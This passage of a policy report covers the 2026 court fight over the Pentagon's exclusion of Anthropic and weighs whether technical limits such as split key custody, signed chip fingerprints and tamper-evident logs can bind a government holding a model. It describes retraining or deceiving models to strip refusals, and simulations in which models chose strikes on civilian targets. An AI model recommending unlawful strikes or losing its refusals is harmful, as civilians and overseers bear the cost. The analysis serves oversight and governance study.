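Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other one, which remained in force. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

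In August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the Section 3252 definition. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Lin also thought the evidence was weak. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The record contained no discussion of less severe measures. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic, first over the contract and later over Mythos, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

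Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them, and that this violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before it acted.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They based their reasoning on the word "manipulate", which they read as skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Anthropic admits that it builds in restrictions that prevent Claude from doing certain tasks. The judges concluded that this met the 2018 act's definition, which depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They added that they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

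On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces from the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it work throughout 2024 and 2025. Officials acted against it only when it rejected the contract term. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because it thought an earlier chance to object would have changed nothing. Anthropic had received the evidence on 19 March and asked Hegseth to reconsider, and he refused on 3 June.

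Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, summarizes her argument. Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words near it in the act, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and argued that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A limit that a supplier writes openly into its contract is not deceptive. Since Henderson thought the act gave Hegseth no power to exclude Anthropic, she did not need to decide the free speech question.

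### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the split comes from the difference in wording between the two laws. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the same First Amendment applies in both courts, and on that issue the judges disagreed about why the government had acted.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin may have reached different conclusions partly because they were judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order to contractors. The rejected contract term explains well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop, or why a firm that caters for an army base could not use Claude to write its menus. So the majority may be right about the exclusion and Lin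 right about the ban and the order.

The majority's reading of the 2018 act is harder to confine to Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI also runs its own safety software around the model it supplies to the Pentagon. Under the majority's definition, these companies also "manipulate" their products. They are protected mainly because the defence secretary has not chosen to exclude them. To do so, he would have to decide that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work.

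On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

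The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. For now, civilian agencies may therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon can still keep it out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

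### Replacing Claude

On 5 June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which deals in part with ending contracts with firms that limit the government's use of their AI. A company that wants to copy Anthropic's two limits therefore has to expect opposition from the White House as well as the defence secretary.

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline passed on 1 September. By Michael's figures, rivals had taken over about nine-tenths of the classified work by 10 September, but the rest still used Anthropic's models, so the Pentagon missed the deadline. Accounts conflict on exactly when Claude left the Maven targeting platform.

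Although the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, it worked with Anthropic on Mythos after the ban. Lin noted that the government never explained why it wanted to work on such projects with a company it called an intolerable risk.

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic was easier to replace for some uses than for others. Several companies sold models about as good as Claude for summarising reports and drafting plans, and officials replaced Anthropic there. They kept working with it on cyber, where Mythos Preview had a clear lead when Anthropic announced it. It also helped that Anthropic never refused to allow offensive cyber operations.

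### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two limits and never signed a contract that allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

It is harder to know whether the limits also held in practice. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its rules on the Pentagon's systems. It relied on the Pentagon's word, both before the dispute and during the months-long phase-out.

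Anthropic told Reuters and the courts that the designation had cost it, or could cost it, billions of dollars in business. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the punishment was at least ten times as large as the contract. The next company may be willing to lose one customer over a principle, but not to lose many others as well. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

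The supplier's refusal may have influenced its rivals' terms. OpenAI's agreement covers the same two subjects, though more loosely. Without the public quarrel, the Pentagon might have had less reason to accept any wording on them.

### If every leading supplier had refused

Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" describes the weakness of Anthropic's position. When one supplier refuses and others are nearly as good, the customer loses only the difference in quality and the cost of switching. Refusal by all of them would have left the Pentagon with four options:

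- It could force a company to supply a model under the Defense Production Act.
- It could run an open model on its own computers.
- It could pay a defence contractor or a smaller developer to build something.
- It could accept the two limits and buy everything else.

Forcing the companies to comply would have been slow and uncertain, since they would surely have gone to court. The military could have started using an open model at once, and neither of the forbidden uses clearly needs the best model. Sorting through purchased location records mostly takes data and computing power. An autonomous drone needs a small model that fits on board, which a specialised contractor can supply. A united refusal might therefore have delayed the military most in advanced planning and cyber work, which the companies were happy to support, and least in the two uses they wanted to prevent.

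Unity among the companies would have made a difference to the fourth option. The Pentagon wanted these models mainly for planning, intelligence, logistics and office work. If every leading company had offered its models for all of that work on condition that the Pentagon accept two limits, insisting on the any-lawful-use clause would have meant doing without all of those companies' models. Hegseth might well have signed, even if he then looked elsewhere for the two forbidden uses.

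Such a front would probably not hold. Suppose each of the four companies with agreements in July 2025 had an 80% chance of standing firm, whatever the others did. The chance that all four would stand firm is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With eight companies, it falls to about 17%.

The companies watch each other, and each refusal makes the remaining business more valuable to whichever company gives in first. A formal agreement between competitors to turn away a customer might break competition law. Staff, however, put pressure on companies to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities, while OpenAI was taking on the work that Anthropic had lost.

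Congress could solve this problem in a way that companies can't, by banning AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans. The ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including an open one, and no supplier would have to risk its business by refusing first. The any-lawful-use clause would also no longer permit this surveillance, because it would be illegal.

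## Whether technical limits can bind a government that holds the model

Anthropic's two limits on military use of Claude existed only in a contract, and the Pentagon could have broken them without the company finding out. A technical limit relies less on the customer keeping its word, because the model or the software around it blocks prohibited requests, or someone can switch the service off. Whether such a limit can bind a government depends mostly on who holds the model's weights and controls the computers they run on.

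### Four custody arrangements

Besides training refusals into the weights, a developer can restrict a model from outside. Instructions that the model reads before each conversation describe its job and what it should avoid. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Logs record users' requests for later review.

How much of this the supplier controls varies with the arrangement:

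| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who sets the instructions and filters | Who sees the logs | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service on the supplier's computers | The supplier | The supplier, though customers add their own instructions | The supplier, unless it has agreed to keep none | The supplier, or its government by order |
| Supplier-run service inside a classified cloud | The supplier, if the government approves the new version | The supplier, within the contract | The government, and the supplier's security-cleared staff if the contract allows | The government or the cloud company, and the supplier if its staff keep enough access |
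| Copy on isolated government computers | The government or its contractor. The supplier can only send a new model | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor |
| Weights the government owns, as in a national project | The government | The government | The government | The government |

In the first arrangement, the supplier can enforce its rules day to day but must obey the law. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the episode as a sign that the US government has no settled way to make such decisions. A government that can order a supplier to stop may also be able to order it to continue, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

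**Example – One order, four arrangements**

A ministry wants a model to search its citizens' location records, which the supplier's rules forbid.

When the model runs on the supplier's own computers, filters may flag requests for military use, and staff can close the account. In a classified cloud, the supplier's cleared staff may notice such requests if the contract lets them read the logs. They then have to decide whether to complain to the ministry or cut off its access.

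A model running on isolated computers may still refuse a military task, but the ministry can reword the request, change the instructions or retrain its copy without the supplier knowing. If the ministry owns the weights, it may have trained the model for such tasks from the start.

### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

The best evidence on the third arrangement comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, was close to that arrangement, although contractors and cloud companies ran some of the computers.

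In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael warned that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors and might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied with sworn statements that the government did not rebut, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company said its part in a deployment ends when it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The delivered model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. Nor can it patch Claude as a software firm patches an office program, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one.

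Claude Gov had monitoring software that gave each request a risk score. But the software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit much the same in April. The court had asked both sides to address the supplier's technical access after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. By August the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government now argued that Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the Pentagon could not trust the company.

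At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Katsas told the lawyers to set aside the worry about a kill switch. He said the Pentagon still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable" and AI three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the September ruling answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch with the same concern about future models.

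The two courts don't contradict each other on the technical facts, because a supplier may have no control over the copy a customer already has but still have considerable control over its replacement.

### How far testing protects the customer

The Pentagon can check a new Claude model before accepting it as a replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model on prompts that imitate real work, then compare the results with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Lin notes in the order that the government never explained why the tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden bias.

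Tests like these should catch a new rule that affects common requests, but they may miss one that affects only rare requests. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 10,000. Testers who try 3,000 requests have about a 26% chance of seeing a refusal. With 30,000 requests, the chance rises to 95%. Neither test would catch a behavior that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

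This partly supports the D.C. Circuit's concern. But it applies to every supplier, including those that accepted the any-lawful-use clause, because none can fully predict what its models will do.

### Why a supplier's influence fades

A government can refuse new versions of a model and keep the old one, so the supplier's influence is limited by how much improvement it can withhold. In cyber operations, that improvement is large. If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, new models after one year could handle tasks about six times as long as the government's old copy could.

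An old model may be good enough for summarising reports for years. A ministry that holds a copy can keep using it after the supplier withdraws in protest, and may hardly notice the difference. The supplier also loses its influence when another company offers an equally good model, as happened when the Pentagon moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic.

A national project's own engineers train every version of the model. No outside supplier can withhold anything from the project, so only those engineers are in a position to refuse.

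### The disputed clause on refusals

A government can remove a model's refusals without holding the weights if it persuades the supplier to train them out. The Pentagon apparently tried this with OpenAI in early 2026, though both deny that OpenAI agreed.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that the government released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

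The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the released papers was marked as a draft. In a separate document signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. That signature does not prove that the released text is the one OpenAI accepted.

When the reporters asked, a Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date.

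OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in "any active" contract with OpenAI, a narrower denial because it does not cover contracts no longer in force.

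Another official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised to find out how the document came to be released, then stopped answering questions. The version signed on 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.)

So the public cannot tell whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. The evidence that the Pentagon wanted it is much stronger, because OpenAI's own explanation depends on that being true.

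It is less clear what the Pentagon meant by "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A more innocent reading is that the Pentagon wanted a tool that would help plan lawful strikes, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. But the phrase would also cover removing a refusal to help with a crime.

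### What OpenAI's cloud can prevent

The safeguards OpenAI describes (cloud-only supply, its own safety software and staff with security clearances) amount to the second arrangement and would give it more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI's software could block a request, and its staff might notice a pattern of misuse.

Supplying the model only through the cloud also creates a physical limit, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a model in a distant data centre. But the model could still choose targets at headquarters and send the list to the drone before the link fails. Cloud-only supply restricts where the model runs, but does much less to limit its part in the decision to strike.

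Amodei called the safety software "safety theater" in a memo to his staff on 27 February, according to a press report cited in Lin's order. He was writing about a rival on the day it won the contract that Anthropic had lost, so his opinion is not neutral. Jones Walker also questions whether the safeguards that companies apply to commercial customers will carry over to classified networks.

Whether technical limits can bind the government may depend more on the contract than on the software. Since OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the Pentagon could presumably demand changes to any filter that blocked a use it considered lawful. The filters would then be most useful against an individual user who broke the Pentagon's own rules.

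### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Some proposals are meant to restrain even a government that owns its model. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for the people they serve.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an unlawful government programme usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may object, resign or tell a journalist. If officials could hand the work to AI agents that obey every order, they would no longer need those people's cooperation. Agents trained to refuse illegal acts would preserve some of this check. Earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into computer code, which works badly for vague rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think such translation is no longer necessary, because today's models can read laws and reason about them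 in ordinary language.

A government with the model's weights could retrain it to comply with forbidden requests. This would take examples of those requests paired with obedient answers, some computing power and a few skilled engineers. Outsiders would not see the change. A user could also deceive the model without changing its weights, for example by falsely stating that a judge had issued a warrant.

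The hardest problem is deciding what the law is. Governments that break the law often have a legal opinion saying their actions are lawful. In 2002 US Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding prisoners was lawful, and the department later withdrew the advice. An agent trained to defer to official legal advice would have followed the 2002 opinion. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might refuse lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, and it would have no democratic mandate to overrule the government.

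The proposal could still help, because officials within a government have different powers. A general or minister without access to the model's weights would have to ask engineers to remove the refusal, and the engineers could decline or report the request. The training would constrain most officials most of the time, although the government as a whole could change it.

Making the model a law-following agent would not keep it out of war, because it would still help plan lawful air strikes. A government that asks for "any lawful use" therefore has little reason in principle to object to such an agent.

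### Splitting custody

Another way to restrain the owner is to keep any single body from having the whole model. Engineers can encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, a ministry, a court, a legislative committee, an auditor and the laboratory that trained the model, so that unlocking the weights requires any three of the five.

The key is the value at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each body gets a different point on the curve. Any three bodies can combine their points to work out the parabola and find the key. Two bodies acting together learn nothing about the key, because every possible key has a parabola that passes through both their points.

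Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. From the late 1950s until 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that took two officers to fire. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

Shared control is harder with an AI model than with a Thor warhead, which nobody could copy during an exercise. A model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the computers while it is unlocked may be able to copy it. Once it had a copy, the ministry would not need the other bodies. Those bodies would know if someone had asked them for their parts of the key, but they might never learn about the copy.

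The British and American officers also answered to different governments. If the president appoints the heads of three of the five bodies, the arrangement does little to restrain the president. Split custody is strongest when at least one necessary part of the key is held by a body the executive cannot dismiss or command, such as an independent court or a foreign partner.

### Hardware that runs only approved versions

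Chipmakers could also build chips that run only approved models. An approving body would compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights and sign it with a secret digital key. Changing even one weight would produce a completely different fingerprint. Before starting the model, the chip would recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. Phones use much the same method to reject altered system software.

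If the ministry retrained a law-following agent, the agent's fingerprint would change and the chip would not run it. To get round this, the ministry would have to obtain the approving body's key, tamper with the chips or buy ordinary ones without the check. A government with its own chip industry could do any of these, and it could also pass a law requiring the approving body to sign the retrained agent.

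Whether anyone would notice a government changing the model depends on who receives the chips' reports. A chip can send a signed statement with a fingerprint of the version it is running, and an overseer who receives these statements would see if they stopped or the fingerprint changed. The overseer would see nothing from a second data centre that it did not know about. The check covers only the files in the fingerprint, so designers would have to include the instructions and filters too, and even then the government could give an approved model a bad order.

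### Outside audit

An auditor can tell a court or a legislature what a government did with its model, but does not block any use of it. Part of what an audit would need already exists, because Claude Gov recorded scores for risky requests. An auditor with the right clearance could read those scores, even though Anthropic could not.

To make tampering harder, each entry in a log can include a fingerprint of the entry before it. If an official deletes an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches, so an auditor who keeps an outside copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the deletion. This method doesn't detect work done on a copy of the model that keeps no log.

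The government can block an audit by classifying the logs or denying the auditor a clearance, without changing the software. An auditor who already has access would at least notice losing it, but the public usually would not, as the blacked-out oversight section in OpenAI's contract suggests.

### The armed forces' objection

Armed forces have good reasons to resist these restraints. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, points out that they need AI systems that somebody can modify and upgrade for them, partly to make sure that new training data have not made a system worse. A headquarters may lose a battle while it waits for three of five bodies to unlock a model. People could die if an agent wrongly refuses to help shoot down an incoming missile.

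They also need to know that the rules will stay the same. Axios reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the D.C. Circuit, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Some critics of military AI share part of this objection. Khlaaf told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies were making decisions in warfare that belong to the state, including those about guardrails.

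This argument is strong against a supplier that keeps a hidden restriction or wants to approve requests during an operation, but weaker against a limit that the legislature has set and commanders can test in advance. Soldiers already work with safety catches, launch codes and rules of engagement that they cannot change alone. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also argued that Hegseth should have considered narrower steps, including controls on how the Pentagon operates Claude, before excluding the company.

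### Which limits bind

A limit binds a government only if breaking it takes something the government does not have. A supplier that keeps the weights can enforce its rules until a law or an order overrides it. A supplier that has handed over a copy can still withhold better models, but this constrains the government only while no rival will sell it comparable ones. If the developer filtered knowledge out of the training data, the model lacks that knowledge until someone trains it back in, which a weapons laboratory could do.

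Signed chip reports, tamper-evident logs, divided keys and auditors mostly make a breach harder to hide. They matter only if someone outside the executive receives the evidence and has the power to act on it. A usage policy always depends on the government's consent. Instructions, filters and trained refusals also depend on it once the government has the weights, though they still restrain officials who can't access the weights.

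A national project would therefore have to divide custody before its model works. Until then, the ministry has no working model to copy, and the other bodies can still demand a share of the key as a condition of funding.

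## Where weapons, intelligence and support uses divide

A civilian project might accept that its government's armed forces will use its model, but still want to limit what they use it for. Soldiers could use it to translate documents and order spare parts, but not to choose targets. Anthropic's two limits and OpenAI's red lines were attempts at this kind of partial separation. It only works if the limits are clear enough that a commander, a supplier and an auditor would agree on whether a given task is allowed.

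### What US policy counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main American definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

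The semi-autonomous category is broad. The software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The operator can also select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as the six tanks at a certain crossroads, and not "any tank of that model".

The directive requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

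Most of what armed forces do with general-purpose models falls outside the directive:

| Use | What the software does | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets after a person activates it | Yes, usually with senior review |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Attacks targets that an operator has selected | Yes, without senior review |
| Decision support | Informs or recommends a decision that a person then takes | Only if it is part of a weapon system |
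| Intelligence | Translates, sorts and interprets information | Only if it is part of a weapon system |
| Cyber operations | Finds flaws and breaks into networks | No, even if the software acts alone |
| Administration | Handles pay, travel and maintenance records | No |

The exemption for cyber operations is a large gap because they are the military task at which general-purpose models are strongest. An AI agent that chose a foreign power company on its own, broke into its network and shut down the grid would not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive.

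These definitions may soon change. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The deadline was 3 September. No new edition had become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 edition by date, so a new edition could leave the company and the Pentagon working from different definitions.

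Outside experts disagree about how much to change the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update that keeps the existing structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links the steps of the kill chain as a separate weapon system, which would bring much decision support under the directive. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

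### One model, four jobs

The table above sorts uses, but a single general-purpose model can serve nearly all of them.

**Example – From engine logs to a strike list**

An air force runs a general-purpose model on its classified network and gives it four jobs, one after another. Nobody retrains or replaces the model.

| Job | Data | Connection to weapons | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise maintenance reports | Engine logs and mechanics' notes | None, except that it helps keep aircraft flying | A mechanic decides what to repair |
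| Summarise intercepted messages | Enemy radio and telephone traffic | None yet | An analyst decides what to believe |
| Rank places of interest | The message summaries, satellite images and drone video | Indirect, because drones watch the highest-ranked places first | An intelligence officer decides where to look |
| Draft a strike list | The ranking, the weapons available and estimates of civilian deaths | Direct, because aircrews receive every target the officer approves | A targeting officer decides what to attack |

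The model does the same kind of work when it summarizes maintenance reports as when it summarizes intercepted messages. Only the data and the person reading the summary change.

The ranking differs because it recommends something. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) separates military AI tools that help commanders understand a situation from those that propose what to do, and considers the second kind riskier. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is an example of the second kind because it is meant to draft operational plans and orders.

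The model's ranking and its strike list could contain the same ten places in the same order, under different headings. The important difference is that an officer's approval of the strike list sends aircraft to those places. If the air force then removed the officer and sent the list straight to armed drones, the drones and the software together would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though the model would be the same one that summarised the engine logs.

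A supplier therefore can't draw this line inside the model. It could train the model to refuse requests for a strike list, but a user could ask for "the ten most important sites" instead. The air force can draw the line much more precisely because it controls the accounts, the data and the network. It could keep the model off the network that carries orders to aircrews, so that a person has to enter each target by hand. But this would slow operations, and commanders would probably press to reconnect the model.

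A supplier that allows intelligence analysis but forbids targeting still affects who gets attacked, even if the ban is well enforced, because the model's mistakes can carry over into targeting. Suppose the model misreads an intercepted message and takes a bakery for a fuel depot. The error moves the bakery up the ranking and onto the strike list. The targeting officer then sees a high-priority site with intelligence to support it, and may not realise that the priority and the intelligence both came from the same misreading.

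This is one reason some humanitarian lawyers now look beyond the weapon itself. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes decision-support systems as fully integrated into current conflicts, mainly in planning, targeting and assessing damage. It argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends more on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement than on how well the technology performs.

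### What is known about use in 2026

The Maven Smart System combines several of these jobs in one product. A May 2024 contract expanded its threat detection and sensor-data merging across the US combatant commands, and the system also supports targeting, according to Drinkall. At the time of that study, there was only indirect evidence that Maven used a language model. Emil Michael confirmed that it did in September 2026, when he said its work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of rivals. It is less clear which of Maven's tasks the language models perform.

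In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports the next month said the forces had used Claude through Palantir. The record in Anthropic's lawsuit partly supports this, since it mentions Claude's use in an unnamed military operation abroad. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly established. It might have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid, and most proposed lines would separate these two uses.

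During the conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions. Journalists reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested targets and ranked them by importance, which the military's statement did not confirm. If those reports are right, a general-purpose model has already done something close to the last two jobs in the example.

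Israel's military has also used automated digital tools in Gaza, some of them based on AI (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

### Which targets models choose in simulations

Little public evidence shows what a general-purpose model recommends when it has to choose targets. Drinkall tested three off-the-shelf models in simulated crises: Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Each simulation began with an air conflict between invented nations. The same model played all six nations over 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were steps short of a strike, such as diplomacy and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each set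 in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions in all. If they used every one, about 1.4% of Llama 3.1's actions and about 0.4% of Gemini 2.5's were strikes on civilian targets. Both shares are small, but one strike on a hospital is enough to break the law. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 were the only two models with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes.

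The dual-use figures are harder to interpret because the laws of war have no middle category between military and civilian objects. An army may attack a bridge if the bridge contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, but the army must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against that advantage. A dual-use strike in the simulation may therefore have been lawful, and the count mainly shows how often a military lawyer would have needed to examine the strike closely.

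The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about real operations, and Drinkall acknowledges most of them. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to strike. The models played whole governments, whereas a decision-support system advises an officer who can reject its suggestions. The study had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better. The three models are also old now, and none had been adapted for military use.

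The differences between models are probably the most useful result, because all three faced the same crises with the same menu of options. An air force that changes only its model may change how many unlawful targets reach the officer. The procedures still determine where support ends and weapons use begins, but the choice of model affects how many unlawful targets those procedures have to catch.

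### How much an officer's approval is worth

The US military's statement about Iran uses human approval as the dividing line. This is consistent with the directive, which distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by whether an operator chooses the targets. But approval on paper doesn't show whether an officer examined a target carefully or just clicked through a list.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions and overlook evidence against them. Research reviewed by Drinkall indicates that it gets worse with a heavy workload, time pressure and high stakes, all common in a wartime headquarters. A language model may add to the problem because it can write a fluent justification for a bad recommendation.

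Armed forces also adopt these systems partly to save time. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, said they "can help accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions". Saving time need not weaken review, because an officer who no longer has to search through files could spend longer on each target. In practice, however, a headquarters may use the time to process more targets.

**Example – Better software, more mistakes**

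An officer reviews 80 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes. The software is wrong about 5% of them, or four targets. At that pace, the officer catches three of the four, so one wrong target gets through.

The air force then installs software that is wrong 2.5% of the time and proposes 320 targets per shift, which leaves the officer 90 seconds for each. Eight of the targets are wrong, and at this speed the officer catches only two. The other six get through, even though the software has half the error rate it had before.

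The numbers are invented, but reports from Gaza suggest that very short reviews do happen. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited unnamed intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to check targets independently. No comparable figure is public for the American operations of 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the approvals were.

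An armed force that wants officers to check each target before approving it can set a minimum review time and show them the original evidence as well as the model's summary. It can also add known false targets to the list during exercises and count how many the officers catch. That count is more informative than the rate at which officers reject targets in real operations, since a very low rejection rate could mean either that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking.

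Procedures also determine who has to approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president for any strike they expected to kill 30 or more civilians, according to a study that Drinkall cites. If software produces the estimate, it can affect who reviews the strike before any person has looked at the target. Under the Iraq rule, an estimate of 29 deaths would leave the decision with a local commander, while an estimate of 31 would send it to Washington.

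Armed forces may still have good reason to use software in targeting. People also bomb the wrong buildings when they are tired and working from paper maps, and a model that has processed every report may identify one of those buildings as a clinic. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepts that decision-support systems may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them properly. It insists that these systems support human decisions without hindering or replacing them, and points out that the law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself.

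### Where the Red Cross, the UN and the EU draw the line

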